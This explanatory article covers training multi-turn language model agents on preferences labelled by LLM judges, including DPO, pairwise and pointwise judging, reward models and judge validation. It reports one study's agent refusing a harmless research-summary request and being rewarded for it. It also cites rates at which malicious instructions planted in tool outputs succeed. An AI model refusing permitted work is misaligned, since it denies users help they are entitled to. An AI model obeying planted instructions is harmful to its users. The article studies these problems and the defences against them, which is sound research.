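# Training multi-turn language model agents on preferences labelled by a language model

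## Agents, trajectories and learning from comparisons

A language model agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, acting on an environment such as a website or a code repository and reading the result before it acts again. Developers usually start from a general-purpose model and train it further on the kind of task they care about. One family of methods does this with comparisons. The agent attempts the same task twice, and a second language model picks the better attempt. Training then makes the agent more likely to act as it did in that attempt and less likely to act as it did in the other. The approach comes from chatbot training, where people compared single replies. With agents, each attempt spans many steps with the environment's responses in between, and the labels come from a language model, which may be wrong.

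The student is the agent being trained. A teacher is any model that supplies the training signal, and a judge is a teacher that scores or compares attempts.

A shopping task will serve as the example throughout. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better than Your Teacher*, quote a request from WebShop, a simulated online shop in which researchers train and test agents: buy gluten-free bacon, 4 oz, in a pack of two, for under 50 dollars. Suppose that the student makes these two attempts:

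| Turn | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search "gluten-free bacon 4 oz pack of 2" | Search "bacon" |
| 2 | Open a listing that comes only as a pack of two | Search "gluten-free bacon 4 oz" |
| 3 | Buy | Open a listing that comes in several pack sizes |
| 4 | | Click "4 oz (pack of 1)" |
| 5 | | Buy |

Both purchases are gluten-free bacon within the budget, but B has the wrong pack size. WebShop scores purchases on product type, attributes, options and price. Pack size is an option, which the agent selects by clicking a button on the product page. In a sample run from *ReAct* (2022), a paper on agents that write out their reasoning between actions, the agent clicks "0.53 ounce (pack of 16)" to meet a request for sixteen packs of banana chips. An agent that gets the option wrong still earns partial credit. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) shows one agent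 that bought a hair treatment without selecting the "3pc" option the customer wanted and scored 0.5, and another that selected it and scored 1.0.

### Turns, states and trajectories

The instruction is $x$. At turn $t$, the agent takes action $a_t$, which includes any reasoning it writes first, and then receives observation $o_t$, here the next web page. An action and its observation make one turn.

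The agent sees only the pages it has opened. It does not see the catalogue, or which products would satisfy the customer. Environments of this sort go by the name of partially observable Markov decision processes: they have a hidden state, and the agent gets at it only through observations. It therefore has to act on the record so far,

$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, call this history the state, whereas Choudhury and Sodhi use that word for the hidden part. Below, "state" means the history $s_t$, and "hidden state" means the hidden part. A teacher can use the hidden state during training, even though the student never sees it. Facts that only the teacher sees are called privileged information. On WebShop, for example, Choudhury and Sodhi give their teacher an example product that meets every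 criterion.

The student is a policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, a probability for each possible action in each state, with $\theta$ standing for the model's weights. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, $\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{T-1}, a_T)$, so $T$ is 3 for A and 5 for B. Its probability has factors from the agent and factors from the environment:

$$p(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \; \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

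Training can change only the first product, since the shop's software produces the pages whatever the student's weights are. Song and colleagues accordingly keep just the agent's part:

$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

If the student takes A's three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the value for A is their product, 0.18. Each action is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the logarithm of the product is a sum of log probabilities over all the action tokens. The observation tokens stay in the model's input, but a mask excludes them from the sum. Without the mask, the student would also be trained to predict shop pages. Leaving out the environment's factors doesn't affect a comparison of two policies on the same trajectory, because the factors are the same for both and cancel in the ratio.

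### Imitating a teacher

The simplest way to train such a policy needs no comparisons. A teacher performs the tasks, and the student learns to predict the teacher's action in each state the teacher passed through. This is behaviour cloning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's trajectories, and it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{teacher}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

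The weakness is that the states in training come from the teacher, as the subscript indicates, while in use they come from the student's own actions. This mismatch is called covariate shift. For example, a student that has only seen clean purchases has no example of what to do after a search as vague as B's first one.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose that each turn costs between 0 and 1, and that the student departs from the teacher's choice with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the teacher's states. Then the expected total cost $J$ of the student $\pi$ and the teacher $\pi^*$ over $T$ turns satisfies

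$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

A sketch of the proof shows where the square comes from. Until its first mistake the student is still in the teacher's states, so the chance that it makes a first mistake at any point in the task is at most $T\epsilon$. After that mistake no guarantee holds, and in the worst case every remaining turn goes wrong, up to $T$ of them at a cost of 1 each. Multiplying the two gives $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1%, the bound on the extra cost is 0.25 for a five-turn task and 9 for a thirty-turn task, the limit that Choudhury and Sodhi set on WebShop. If one mistake did not lead to others, the bound for thirty turns would be 0.3.

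The bound is tight, in that some problems do show quadratic growth, but it is still a worst case. A shopper who opens the wrong listing can usually go back. Ross and colleagues have a second bound that takes this into account. Measure $\epsilon$ on the states that the student itself visits, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Then

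$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

If the agent can recover from a mistake in a few turns, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If one action can ruin the whole attempt, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears. To reach a low error rate in the states it visits, the student needs a training signal in those states. The imitation method DAgger collects this signal. Comparisons between the student's own attempts also provide one, which is one of the main arguments for using them.

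Li and colleagues looked for covariate shift in a coding agent. They fine-tuned a student with 4 billion parameters on the trajectories of a larger teacher model and had it attempt 100 programming tasks. In the states the student reached, they measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between its token probabilities and the teacher's, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ. The divergence fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. When the training data also included teacher labels for states that the student had helped to reach, the divergence stayed near 0.10. One would expect this pattern from covariate shift, although overfitting to a fixed set of demonstrations could explain part of the rise. The rise is also modest and far from the worst case in the theorem.

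### From comparisons to a loss

A demonstration shows one good response to a prompt. A preference records which of two responses is better, and to learn from it one needs some account of how the label came about. The usual account is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a worth or reward $r(x,y)$ that nobody observes directly. The labeller perceives both rewards with some random error and names the one that looks larger. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show that if the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability that $y_1$ wins is

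$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to $x$ changes no probability. The model also assumes that all responses can be ranked on a single scale. A judge that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates this assumption, because no three rewards can produce that cycle of preferences.

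The older way to use this model has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs a numerical score, to the labelled pairs. They then train the policy by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that a single loss on the pairs can replace both stages. Their derivation of direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the goal of the second stage:

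$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away from the reference is penalized. Without this penalty, the policy could drift to responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

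Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

This would be a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, except that the latter does not sum to 1 and so is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum fixes that. The sum is the normalising term, or partition function:

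$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the minimum is at $\pi = \pi^*$, where the divergence is zero. The best policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted towards high reward.

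As a recipe this is of little use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. The trick is to read the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Now let $y_w$ be the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, and form the reward gap that the Bradley-Terry model requires:

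$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log Z(x).$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms are equal and cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can evaluate. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, ask for the weights that make the observed labels most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

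$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],$$

where $h_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the log-ratio for a response: how much more probable the student makes it than the reference does, on a logarithmic scale.

At the start of training, the student is identical to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs where the rejected response has the higher log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

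The size of $\beta$ is easy to misjudge. At 0.1, their default and also the value Song and colleagues use on WebShop, the modelled preference for the chosen side reaches 90% only once that side's odds against the rejected side have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Spread over 200 action tokens, this is a change of about 12% per token.

The derivation treats $y$ as one reply to one prompt and includes no environment. Song and colleagues replace $y$ with a whole trajectory, using A as $y_w$ and B as $y_l$, and sum the log-probabilities of the action tokens. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) object that over several turns the normalising term depends on the current state and no longer cancels.

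### Comparing and correcting

A teacher can use trajectory B in two ways. As a judge, it compares B with A and reports that A is better. As a corrector, it writes the action the student should have taken at turn 4, which is to click "4 oz (pack of 2)".

The judge's verdict is one bit of information about eight turns. It does not single out turn 4, so the DPO loss lowers the probability of B's sensible second search along with that of its bad click. A correction identifies the turn and shows what to do instead, but the teacher has to know what to do instead. Choudhury and Sodhi argue that correcting a student is often harder than doing the task oneself, because the teacher must first undo what the student has done. For example, if a household agent has put the wrong object in the microwave, the teacher has to take it out before heating the mug. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements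 are often easier to collect from human labellers than expert demonstrations, but this does not show that a language model can easily judge a long trajectory.

The loss does not show whether the teacher wrote the chosen actions or judged them. Choudhury and Sodhi train the student to imitate their teacher's corrected actions. In a variant, they use the same corrections as the chosen actions in preference pairs and the student's original actions as the rejected ones. The variant is preference training by any technical definition, even though no judge compared the actions. It is therefore useful to ask of every study who wrote the chosen trajectory or action, and who or what labelled it as better. The label may come from a judge, a trained reward model or the environment, as with WebShop's score.

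| Study | Who wrote the chosen side | Who or what labelled it |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, standard procedure | The model before preference training | Human labellers |
| Song and colleagues, on WebShop | A human or GPT-4 demonstrator, unless the student scored higher | The environment's reward |
| Choudhury and Sodhi, preference variant | A teacher with privileged information | Nobody; the correction counts as better by assumption |

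What can be concluded from a result depends on who wrote the trajectories and where the labels came from. If a stronger model wrote the chosen trajectory, the student may improve by copying that model, and the comparison may add little. If the environment supplied the labels, a good result is not evidence that a judge could have supplied them. In the bacon example, the student wrote both trajectories, and the judge has to notice the wrong pack size without seeing WebShop's score.

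## Having a language model label the trajectories

A judge can detect the wrong pack size only if its prompt includes the pack size. If the prompt contains only the request and the last page of each attempt, and that page confirms the order without listing the options, A and B look equally good. If the prompt contains the full trajectories, the judge has access to the student's click on "4 oz (pack of 1)" at turn 4 of B.

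### What the judge sees

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a set of trajectory pairs for testing judges. They give each judge the tool descriptions, the conversation with the user and the whole trajectory, including what the tools returned. A judge that reads only the final answer would not notice when a fluent summary contradicts the tools' output. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, also include the agent's written reasoning, and want their judge to penalise an unsafe step even when the attempt ends well. One risk of including the reasoning is that a plausible explanation from the agent can make a bad action look sensible.

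A transcript may still leave out information the judge needs. For example, an agent that edits a spreadsheet can report success and leave the wrong number in a cell. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reruns the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment, so that the judge, an agent with its own tools, can open the files or query the database in their final state. On the benchmark's 516 trajectories, judges with tools scored on average 0.13 higher than judges that only read the record in F1, a 0-to-1 measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. The method needs an environment that behaves the same way each time, so it would suit a simulated shop better than a real one. The benchmark leaves out shopping and travel searches because prices and links change too quickly.

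Developers can also show the judge a reference answer, such as a product that meets every criterion in the bacon request. With this privileged information, the judge doesn't have to solve the task itself. But several products may satisfy the customer, and the judge may mark down a good purchase because it differs from the reference. The judge may also reward the student for a lucky guess.

### What the judge is asked

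A pointwise judge assesses one trajectory at a time, and a pairwise judge compares two. Either can work on whole attempts or on single turns:

| Question | A correct answer for the bacon task |
|---|---|
| Did this attempt satisfy the request? | A: yes. B: no. |
| How good is this attempt, from 1 to 5? | A: 5. B: perhaps 3. |
| Which attempt is better, or are they equal? | A |
| At turn 4 of B, which click is better, "pack of 1" or "pack of 2"? | "pack of 2" |

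Pointwise questions need a standard, which can be split into parts. The judge in *ParaAgent* (2026) gives separate verdicts of yes, partial or no on the quality, faithfulness and utility of an agent's answer, and training treats "partial" as "no". *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write small software tools. Its judge scores the code, the description of the code's inputs and the overall quality. The paper keeps the judge's score apart from the result of running the tool, so that training can weight the two separately. For the shopping task, a rubric could list product type, attributes, options and price. A judge that must fill in a line for "options" is less likely to overlook the pack size, but whoever writes the rubric has to know in advance that options matter.

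Asking a language model about single turns shows where an attempt went wrong, but the model has to predict what would have happened next. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) takes a state from a recorded trajectory, the tool the agent called there and a plausible alternative. The model predicts a short continuation for each call and judges whether it would complete the task. The paper puts both options in one prompt so that the model applies the same standard to each, then repeats the question several times and averages the answers.

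A judge can also rank a whole batch at once. In an experiment from *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a language model ranks descriptions of several simulated moon landings every 20 steps, and every pairwise label comes from that ranking. Unlike labels from separate comparisons, labels from one ranking can't form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The judge's instructions included a preference for landing on the left, which the simulator's reward ignores. In all five training runs, at least 97% of landings were on the left, compared with 52% with the simulator's reward. The result shows that a judge can convey a requirement that nobody has programmed into the reward, although the controller was not a language model agent.

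### Pointwise against pairwise

Agarwal and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge by training agents with each. The agents use tools on tasks, some harmless, some harmful and some with malicious instructions planted in them. At each turn the agent plans, optionally writes out a safety check, and then calls a tool, answers or refuses.

For each task, the student makes four attempts. GPT-4o compares every pair, which takes $4 \times 3/2 = 6$ calls, each with the two trajectories in random order. It answers that the first is better, that the second is better or that they are the same. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of its row in the resulting table. In one example, the user asks for a summary of research on the sound frequencies used in therapy:

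| Attempt | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Gives a general answer from memory | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3. Lists frequency ranges from memory | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4. Finds a research file and summarises it | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | – | 2.5 |

Attempt 4 beats attempt 1, and 1 beats 2, but 2 ties with 4, so these verdicts don't fit on a single scale. Adding up the rows still produces a ranking.

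The rewards go to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and not to DPO. GRPO is a policy-gradient method: it samples attempts from the current student and shifts probability towards those with high rewards. It measures each reward $R_i$ against the others in the group,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

and raises the probability of the agent's tokens where this advantage is positive. Here the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.79, so the advantages are 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 and 1.26. (The full reward also has a term for correct formatting and a penalty for long turns, which this calculation leaves out.) The refusal has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely, even though the request is harmless and the judge's prompt says that agents should not refuse harmless requests. Agarwal and colleagues include the example partly to show this leftover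 caution.

The points from six comparisons always add up to six, so four bad attempts receive the same total as four good ones. The reward shows only which attempts were better than the others.

Agarwal and colleagues give two reasons for preferring pairwise comparisons. First, a pairwise judge only has to choose between two concrete attempts, while a pointwise judge needs an absolute standard that works across very different tasks. Second, their pointwise judge returns only "appropriate" or "inappropriate", so if all four attempts get the same label, every advantage from the judge is zero and the student learns nothing about safety from that group. Pairwise verdicts can still distinguish between four acceptable attempts.

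To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, once with the pointwise judge. They also repeated the pairwise training six times, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance:

| Measure | Before training | Pointwise, one run | Pairwise, mean of six runs (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on harmful tasks (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 (0.03–0.15) |
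| Harmful tasks refused (higher is better) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 (0.75–0.94) |
| Success of malicious instructions in tool outputs (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.33 (0.25–0.43) |
| Score on harmless tasks it did not refuse (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 (0.56–0.62) |

The pairwise mean is better on every row, but the pointwise run is within the range of the pairwise runs on the first two rows and just outside it on the last two. With a single pointwise run, this is modest evidence for pairwise judging. The pointwise judge also judged each trajectory on its own and had only two labels, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. A pointwise judge with a scale from 1 to 7 would produce fewer identical rewards and might close some of the gap. The experiment also doesn't show how the same verdicts would have worked as DPO pairs.

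Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a reason to prefer absolute scores. They took pairs of chatbot replies, recorded which one a judge preferred, and rewrote the other to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Pairwise judges, which compare replies side by side, switched to the rewritten reply in about 35% of cases, against 9% for judges that scored each reply separately from 1 to 7. In a second test, both replies followed all the formatting instructions and differed only in style. Separate scores were equal at least 84% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie at most 7.3% of the time and otherwise had only the difference in style to choose on.

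The judges were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and read single replies rather than records of tool use. Absolute scores may also be stable partly because they are coarse, since a judge that gives most replies the same score will miss real differences as well as irrelevant ones. Pairwise judges can declare ties more often than these did. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' training runs, about half of the verdicts were ties at the start and about three quarters were by step 50. As ties become more common, pairwise rewards lose their advantage, because a group of four attempts that all tie also produces no update.

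Pairwise judging also takes more compute. Scoring sixteen attempts separately takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120, and each pairwise prompt holds two trajectories. Wang and colleagues suspect that this doubled length is why pairwise judges lose so much accuracy on very long trajectories. DPO needs only one winner and one loser, so a developer can score all sixteen attempts separately and then have the judge compare only the promising pairs.

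### From verdicts to labels

Judges often favour a trajectory because of its place in the prompt. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o chose the first trajectory in about 60% of comparisons. They randomised the order, so neither trajectory benefits on average, but the bias still makes individual labels noisier. The other remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped the second time.

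For the bacon task, the first prompt shows A and then B, and the judge answers "first". The second prompt shows B and then A. If the judge now answers "second", it has chosen A both times, and the developer records A as chosen and B as rejected. If it answers "first" again, it has chosen each trajectory once, so the developer records a tie, which under DPO usually means dropping the pair.

Suppose that the judge is right 80% of the time in each order and that its errors in the two orders are independent. The two verdicts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

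$$P(\text{agree}) = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68, \qquad P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94.$$

Suppose a language model picks the better of two trajectories 80% of the time, and its errors are independent between calls. Labelling 100 pairs with one call each would give 80 right labels and 20 wrong ones. Using two calls per pair, and keeping a label only when both agree, would give 64 right labels and 4 wrong ones, and leave 32 pairs unlabelled. Losing those pairs is worthwhile if trajectories are easy to produce.

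But the errors are probably not independent, because the same model reads the same two trajectories both times. *BabelJudge* (2026) calls a judge's failure to notice a wrong value passed to a tool "argument blindness". The "pack of 1" click is an example, and a judge that overlooks it in one order will probably overlook it in the other. If the correlation between the two errors is $\rho$, the chance that both verdicts are right and the chance that both are wrong each rise by $\rho \times 0.8 \times 0.2$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the verdicts agree 84% of the time, and when they agree they are right only 86% of the time. With $\rho = 1$, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, the same as with a single call.

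Judging each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts removes errors that depend on order, but leaves other errors in place. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, had a judge label 382 pairs of short Chinese texts in both orders and kept the 307 on which the verdicts agreed. In 68% of those, the chosen text was the shorter one. After DPO on 240 of the pairs, a 0.6-billion-parameter model asked for about 300 characters wrote a median of 75. The texts were single replies and the model was small, but the mechanism would be the same for trajectories, because a judge that always prefers the shorter attempt gives the same verdict in both orders.

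Dropping ties also tends to leave pairs with larger or more obvious differences, because close comparisons are most likely to produce conflicting verdicts. GRPO can keep the ties by giving each side half a point, as Agarwal and colleagues do.

Using several judges is another way to catch errors. With three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time, but again shared blind spots reduce the gain. Wang and colleagues combine a panel with both kinds of question:

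1. Three judges score each trajectory from 1 to 5 against a rubric for that type of task, and the median becomes its score. None of the judges is a model that produced the trajectories.
2. A further review follows if the three scores differ by 2 or more, if the judges disagree about a critical fault or if two candidates tie. Cases that remain unclear are dropped.
3. A high-scoring trajectory becomes the chosen side, and a lower-scoring one becomes the rejected side. A gap of 1 between the medians makes a hard pair, and a gap of 2 or more an easy one.
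4. A separate pairwise judge compares the two directly, and only pairs on which it confirms the direction survive.

Suppose A scores 5, 5 and 4, and B scores 5, 3 and 3 because one judge missed the pack size. The medians are 5 and 3, so B's mistaken 5 doesn't affect the label. But it makes B's scores differ by 2, so B goes to review. Wang and colleagues used this method to build a test set, where a wrong label is especially harmful. For training data, a developer might accept more errors to get more pairs.

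### Trained reward models instead of prompted judges

A prompted judge is an existing language model given instructions, whereas a reward model must first be trained on labelled examples. The DPO loss doesn't use a reward model, but one can still be used to decide which attempt or action is labelled as chosen. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat fixed rules, language model judges and learned rewards as separate tiers, and see a trend towards combining them.

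Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, train a reward model that scores single turns, which they call a critic. In their programming task, the student has up to ten rounds to ask a simulated colleague about a vaguely described Python function before it submits code. Ten hidden unit tests then decide whether it succeeded. The critic reads the reference solution $c$, which the student never sees. Its score for an action $a_t$ of $L$ tokens is the average log-ratio per token,

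$$A_\phi(s_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t^l \mid s_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}.$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the critic's own language model and $a_t^{<l}$ are the tokens of the action before token $l$. To train it, Zhou and colleagues pair a more successful trajectory $\tau^+$ with a less successful one $\tau^-$ for the same task, add up the scores over each trajectory's turns, and minimise

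$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t\in\tau^+}A_\phi - \beta\sum_{t\in\tau^-}A_\phi\Big).$$

This closely resembles the DPO loss on whole trajectories, but it trains the critic instead of the student. The labels don't mark which turns were good, so the critic has to learn that from many pairs. The reference solution helps because it shows whether a question to the colleague was about something the function depends on.

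The student is trained second, using ordinary DPO. At each turn, the student proposes 16 actions and the critic ranks them. The chosen action is drawn at random from the top half and the rejected action from the bottom half. Because all 16 actions follow the same history, the normalising term cancels, as it does for single replies.

An 8-billion-parameter student solved 22.4% of the programming tasks before training, 34.4% after DPO on whole trajectories and 40.4% after SWEET-RL, the same as GPT-4o. Without the reference solution, the student trained with the critic solved only 31.2%, less than with DPO on whole trajectories. Without dividing by $L$, the student's responses became shorter and shorter, and success fell to 3.6%. The critic also needs a lot of data. With 3,000 training samples, SWEET-RL did worse than DPO on whole trajectories.

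Zhou and colleagues tried replacing the critic with a prompted 8-billion-parameter model, which picked the best of several actions at each turn. The model had not been trained as a judge, and it was also given the reference solution. It helped a little, but length and formatting too easily influenced its choices.

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gets its turn-level scores from search. An agent explores each task as a tree, trying several actions from a state and playing each one through to the end. A state's value is the average final reward of the attempts that pass through it. An 8-billion-parameter reward model then learns to predict these values from the trajectory so far by minimising the squared error. Its training tasks come from WebShop and two other text environments, one with household chores and one with science experiments.

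Xia and colleagues compared it with a prompted judge and with an "implicit" reward model, which learns from final rewards alone and scores a turn by its log-ratio. The agent made five attempts at each task and one of the three selectors picked the attempt to keep:

| Selection | WebShop | Average over nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None: one attempt, always taking the likeliest token | 57.8 | 52.7 |
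| Prompted judge | 55.6 | 52.1 |
| Implicit reward model | 60.5 | 54.7 |
| Reward model trained on search values | 62.4 | 61.5 |

The prompted judge did slightly worse than no selection. It may still have chosen no worse than chance, because the five attempts used random sampling and may have been weaker on average than the single one. The judge was again an 8-billion-parameter model, so the result is weak evidence about much stronger judges.

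Removing the observations from the reward model's input had little effect, leaving an average of 61.2, and removing the agent's reasoning instead gave 61.1. Removing both, leaving only the actions, lowered the average to 58.3, though the WebShop score stayed at 62.4. This makes sense for shopping, where the text of a click often reveals the mistake, as "4 oz (pack of 1)" does. In a maze, where an action means little without the agent's surroundings, the score fell from 80 to 44. Xia and colleagues used the reward model's scores only to guide an agent's search, not to train the agent. They either picked one of five finished attempts or kept the five most promising partial attempts after each turn. The second method raised the average over the nine tasks from 61.5 to 63.3.

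In both studies, the reward model's training labels came from the environment, through unit tests in one and task rewards in the other. A reward model can spread such rewards over individual turns and then score new attempts without running the tests again. If the environment provides no rewards, the labels have to come from people or from a prompted judge, whose errors the reward model may learn. A prompted judge needs no training labels, and a developer can change its criteria by editing its prompt. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge that can run code to check its reasoning and that learns by reinforcement learning to match known preference labels. It reads, reasons and gives a verdict like a prompted judge, but it needs those labels for training.

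## Testing whether the judge is good enough

A judge has to accurately label the pairs used in training. Both attempts in such a pair usually come from the same student, so they tend to be close in quality. In the bacon example, the good and bad purchases differ by one click. A judge that can tell a strong model's purchase from a weak model's failure may still do no better than chance on these closer pairs. The judge also has to catch a mistake whether it occurs at turn 4 of 5 or turn 4 of 40. To do so, it needs evidence of the mistake in its prompt.

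Some judges have the evidence and still get the answer wrong. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges in Darkroom, a 10-by-10 grid where an agent earns one point for each step it spends on a goal square. The prompt named the goal and listed every square that each trajectory visited, so the judge mostly had to count. Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did poorly because they miscounted. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1's labels matched the true reward on all 100 random pairs. Dong and colleagues credit tool use. In a sample response, GPT-4.1 runs a few lines of Python and finds that the two trajectories spent 68 and 71 steps on the goal. But the comparison changed both the model and the tools, so GPT-4.1 might have done well without the code. A developer could also count the steps with ordinary software and add the totals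 to the prompt.

### Labelling a sample by hand

The most direct test is to have people label some of the student's own trajectories and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. For the shopping agent, it could go like this:

1. The current student attempts 200 tasks twice each, with the same settings as in training.
2. Two people independently mark the better attempt in each pair, or a tie. They can open any page in the shop, including pages that the judge will not see.
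3. The developer records how often the two people agree. They then discuss the pairs on which they differ and settle on a label.
4. The judge compares each pair in both orders, with the exact prompt intended for training. Its accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human labels.
5. The developer breaks the errors down by trajectory length, type of task and surface features such as the amount of written reasoning.

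With 200 pairs, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points at 95% confidence. This sample is large enough to show that the judge does better than chance, but usually too small to tell whether a judge that scores 83% is better than one that scores 80%.

Agreement between the two people matters because a judge can hardly match labels on which people themselves disagree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

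$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random with their usual frequencies. If they agree on 90% of pairs and each picks each side half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 0.8.

*ParaAgent* tested its judge on 100 trajectories, using human labels for the quality, faithfulness and utility of each answer. The judge that supplied the training reward, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, agreed with the human labels 89% of the time on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on utility. A model with 27 billion parameters agreed 89%, 76% and 78% of the time. The largest difference between the two models, on faithfulness, is only seven trajectories, so it is weak evidence that the bigger model judges better.

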